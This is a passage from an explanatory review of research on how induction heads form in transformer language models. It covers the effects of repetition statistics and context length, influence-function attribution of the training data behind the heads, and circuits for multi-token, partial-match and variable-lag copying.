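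Model size had no significant effect on the number of updates needed. The estimated effect is close to zero, but its confidence interval is wide enough that a model 100 times larger could need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates. Very small models may be an exception. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained four small Pythia models and saved them at frequent intervals. To cover the formation of the main induction head, it used steps 1,000 to 2,000 for the 14-million-parameter model, but steps 0 to 800 for the 160-million-parameter model. The smaller model is outside the range that Aoyama and colleagues tested.

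### How much repetition the text needs

Aoyama and colleagues measure repetition in a text with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four complete a repeated pair ("A B" and "E F"), so the reliability is 0.5.

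They generated sequences of 64 tokens from the bigram statistics of web text while imposing chosen values of the two numbers on the second half of each sequence. They then trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which they fitted as

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

On this curve, the fit predicts a best prefix-matching score of 0.5. The required reliability falls from 0.89 when 1% of tokens are repeats to 0.37 at 10% and 0.20 at 50%.

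Reliability matters much more than frequency for forming induction heads. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives the same number of repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination produced induction heads. This makes sense if prediction errors drive learning, because when copying is wrong nine times out of ten, most opportunities to copy shift the weights against copying.

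The boundary does not transfer directly to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. At that frequency the formula requires a reliability of 0.30, yet induction heads did form in models trained on this text with 64-token contexts. The formula probably doesn't fit because the generator gave every token the same reliability. In real text, a surname may follow a first name almost every time, while the word after "the" varies. A head can learn from the reliable pairs even if the average reliability is low.

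A third experiment used fully artificial word statistics. When the underlying statistics made each token independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some heads still raised the logit of the right token, which suggests that the models copied in another way. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and tokens also fell into categories whose members had similar successors.

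### Do longer contexts slow learning down?

The memory account predicts that copying takes longer to learn in longer contexts. In Muşat and colleagues' model, the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. In the web-text runs, however, induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer.

These results are compatible because lengthening the context has different effects in the two settings. In the theoretical model, each sequence has one prediction to learn from and the gradient is an average over unlimited data, so a longer context only adds wrong positions to choose from. In text, a longer context also adds predictions to every update and makes repeated pairs more common. Aoyama and colleagues think these two benefits outweigh the added difficulty in their runs. They contrast their results with a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, in which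 longer contexts delayed learning on a recall task that isolates the difficulty of retrieval.

Longer contexts require more tokens before induction heads form, but larger batches increase the token count even more, without adding wrong positions to the context. Counting tokens instead of updates therefore doesn't settle whether retrieval difficulty matters in text.

The repeated runs give better evidence. With a batch size of 16, going from 64 to 256 tokens of context cut the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by a factor of 3.0. Going from 256 to 1,024 cut it by a factor of 2.1, and doubling again to 2,048 cut it by only 1.1. The benefit of longer contexts therefore fades, as it would if a growing difficulty were offsetting it. In other runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads may even have formed later at the largest sizes. Aoyama and colleagues suspect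 that retrieval difficulty dominates once the other effects level off, but they call this explanation only plausible. The memory account is therefore compatible with the data from text, but nobody has observed the quadratic growth it predicts in models trained on text.

At a fixed context size, the prefix-matching score rose faster when a larger share of training sequences contained repeated pairs, but the start of the rise didn't change significantly. Models trained with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, and more than 95% of those sequences contained no repeated pair.

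### Which training examples build the heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traces induction heads to individual training examples using influence functions, which estimate how a measured quantity would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The researchers measured how strongly a head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, and considered only that head's own parameters. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored about a million examples and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores.

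They then retrained the models with altered data. Removing the selected examples delayed the induction head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen examples had little effect. Either way, the head eventually reached a similar strength. Its score also rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples, so its formation doesn't depend on a few special texts.

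The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, program code, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless characters. Repeated pairs don't fully explain their effect, because when the researchers inserted control texts with the same repeated pairs and triples and similar subject matter and entropy, these helped less than the selected examples. The researchers also had a language model write programs that generate text with the same kinds of structure. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four Pythia models by 10% to 16% over the same training period.

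In one variation, examples were chosen with a measure that uses only the head's attention and leaves out its value and output matrices. These examples were less effective. In the main experiments, the researchers judged the heads by their prefix-matching score, which also depends only on attention. If they did so here too, then examples chosen partly for training the output side improved matching more than examples chosen for matching alone. We would expect this from the memory account, because the gradient of the matching memory depends on the output side. But the attention-only measure may also just be noisier, so the result is at best supporting evidence for that account.

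The order in which the two attention heads form is less clear in these models. In all four, the previous-token head that the researchers studied was one layer before the induction head, as the circuit requires. The training period they chose to cover its formation ended before the induction head's, by 800 steps in the smallest model and by 100 in the others, so attention to the previous token may sharpen first in text. A previous-token head also helps with other predictions, such as those that depend on the last two tokens, so it can receive a gradient before the rest of the copying circuit forms.

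When the training data was altered, in-context learning on Wikipedia text improved or declined along with the strength of the induction heads. This is better evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning than the fact that both appear at the same time in training, though the repetitive examples may also have trained other parts of the model that help with in-context learning.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. This compensation between heads, which the researchers describe as a preliminary observation, makes effects on a single head harder to interpret. In the 14-million-parameter model, no score changed by more than about 0.1.

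*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) builds a copying head into the architecture. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads with an induction score above 0.3. Models with the built-in head had only four such heads in the rest of the network, and they copied better. This fits the idea that heads learn from the prediction errors that the rest of the model leaves.

### Matching on more than one token

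*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also looked for influential examples in two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, without retraining them. Many of the top examples repeated a structure instead of exact tokens, such as a table with a month and a number on each line. Olsson and colleagues had found that some induction heads complete abstract patterns.

The three-memory circuit can't do this because it compares one token with one stored token. It even fails on some exact repetitions. In "c b x a b y a b", the final "b" matches the positions of both "x" and "y", since each comes after a "b", so the circuit splits its attention equally between them. It would also have to compare the token before each "b" to tell that "y" is the better guess.

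*What One Cannot, Two Can* describes a circuit that matches the last $k$ tokens. In the simpler version, the first layer has two heads. At every position, one computes a weighted sum of the last $k$ tokens, including the current one, and the other computes the same kind of sum for the $k$ tokens before the current one. The weights triple with each step back, so each sum also encodes the order of the tokens. Feed-forward layers and normalisation scale both sums to length 1, and the second layer compares them.

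For $k = 2$, the sum for the final "a b" is proportional to $b + 3a$. The position of "y" holds the same sum for its two preceding tokens, so it scores 1, while the position of "x" holds $b + 3c$ and scores 0.1. Reversing the order to "b a" would give 0.6.

The scores are closer together if only the most recent token differs. Such a near miss scores 0.9 for two tokens and 0.999 for four different tokens. The gap between a near miss and an exact match shrinks about ninefold with each additional token, so the second layer must be about nine times as strong each time to keep its attention equally sharp. The main theorem requires only one head in the first layer, but the paper's analysis of training covers only single-token matches.

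### Using partial matches

Exact matches quickly become rare as the number of tokens to match grows. With five possible tokens there are 25 different pairs, so in a sequence of 64 tokens each pair appears only two or three times on average, and some never appear. A model that counts only exact matches would often have very few examples to base its predictions on.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that a two-layer circuit can solve this problem by keeping its attention soft. The first layer has $k$ heads, and each copies the token from a different distance. A single head in the second layer then gives each position a weight of

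$$e^{\beta m}$$

where $m$ is the number of the last $k$ tokens that match and $\beta$ is the strength of the match. Suppose $k = 2$ and $\beta = 3$, and a sequence has 2 full matches, 20 positions where one token matches and 40 where none do. The full matches get 65% of the attention and the partial ones 32%. Without any full matches, the partial ones would get about 90%. The circuit therefore relies on shorter patterns when longer ones are missing, much as classical n-gram models combine counts for patterns of different lengths.

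In the original copying task, attention had to be sharp because a trigger always had the same output within a sequence. When the next token is uncertain, a very large $\beta$ discards useful evidence.

A start token gives the circuit a second way to handle sparse data. If the token has a constant score, it takes a fixed amount of weight, which the circuit spreads evenly over all tokens. This is the same as adding a small number to every count. With five tokens and an added count of 1 each, a single exact match gets 1/6 of the attention, while ten get 10/15. The circuit can therefore rely more on ten matches than on one. Wang and Sato's formula for sharp attention doesn't allow this because it depends only on shares.

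D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers, including a standard one with feed-forward layers and normalisation, on chains with five tokens in which the next token depends on the last two. Without a start token, the trained models relied on partial matches. When they had a start token and each pair's successors were independent of other pairs' successors, they used the added counts and came close to the best possible predictions. When pairs with the same last token tended to have similar successors, the models kept using partial matches even with a start token, and gave more weight to a match on the most recent token. The researchers haven't derived the best values of $\beta$ or shown that training must find this circuit, and they tested it only on small artificial chains.

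### Choosing how far back to look

The first layer of the three-memory circuit always attends one token back because the previous-token memory stores that distance in its weights. The circuit can't use a different distance for a different text.

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, designed a task that requires such a switch. Each sequence has its own lag, which might be 1, 2 or 3. With a lag of 2, every token depends only on the token two places before it. The probabilities of moving from one token to another are the same in all sequences, so a model can store them in its weights, but it has to infer the lag from the context.

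Their circuit needs three attention layers:

1. The first layer checks how well each possible lag would have predicted each token, using the stored probabilities.
2. The second layer averages these results over the whole sequence, with one head per lag.
3. The third layer gives most of its attention to the token at the lag with the highest average, and the model predicts the next token from it.

Suppose the averages for two possible lags are 0.6 and 0.4. The third layer multiplies them by a constant before applying the softmax. If the constant is 20, the lag with the higher average gets 98% of the attention. In some cases, the circuit's predictions converge to those based on the most likely lag as the sequence gets longer.

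Trained three-layer transformers performed as well as this construction and had similar attention patterns, while two-layer attention-only models couldn't solve the task. A model could avoid choosing a lag by matching on all the tokens back to the longest lag, but it would need far more context. With five possible tokens and lags of up to 3, it would have to estimate $5^4 = 625$ probabilities from each sequence.
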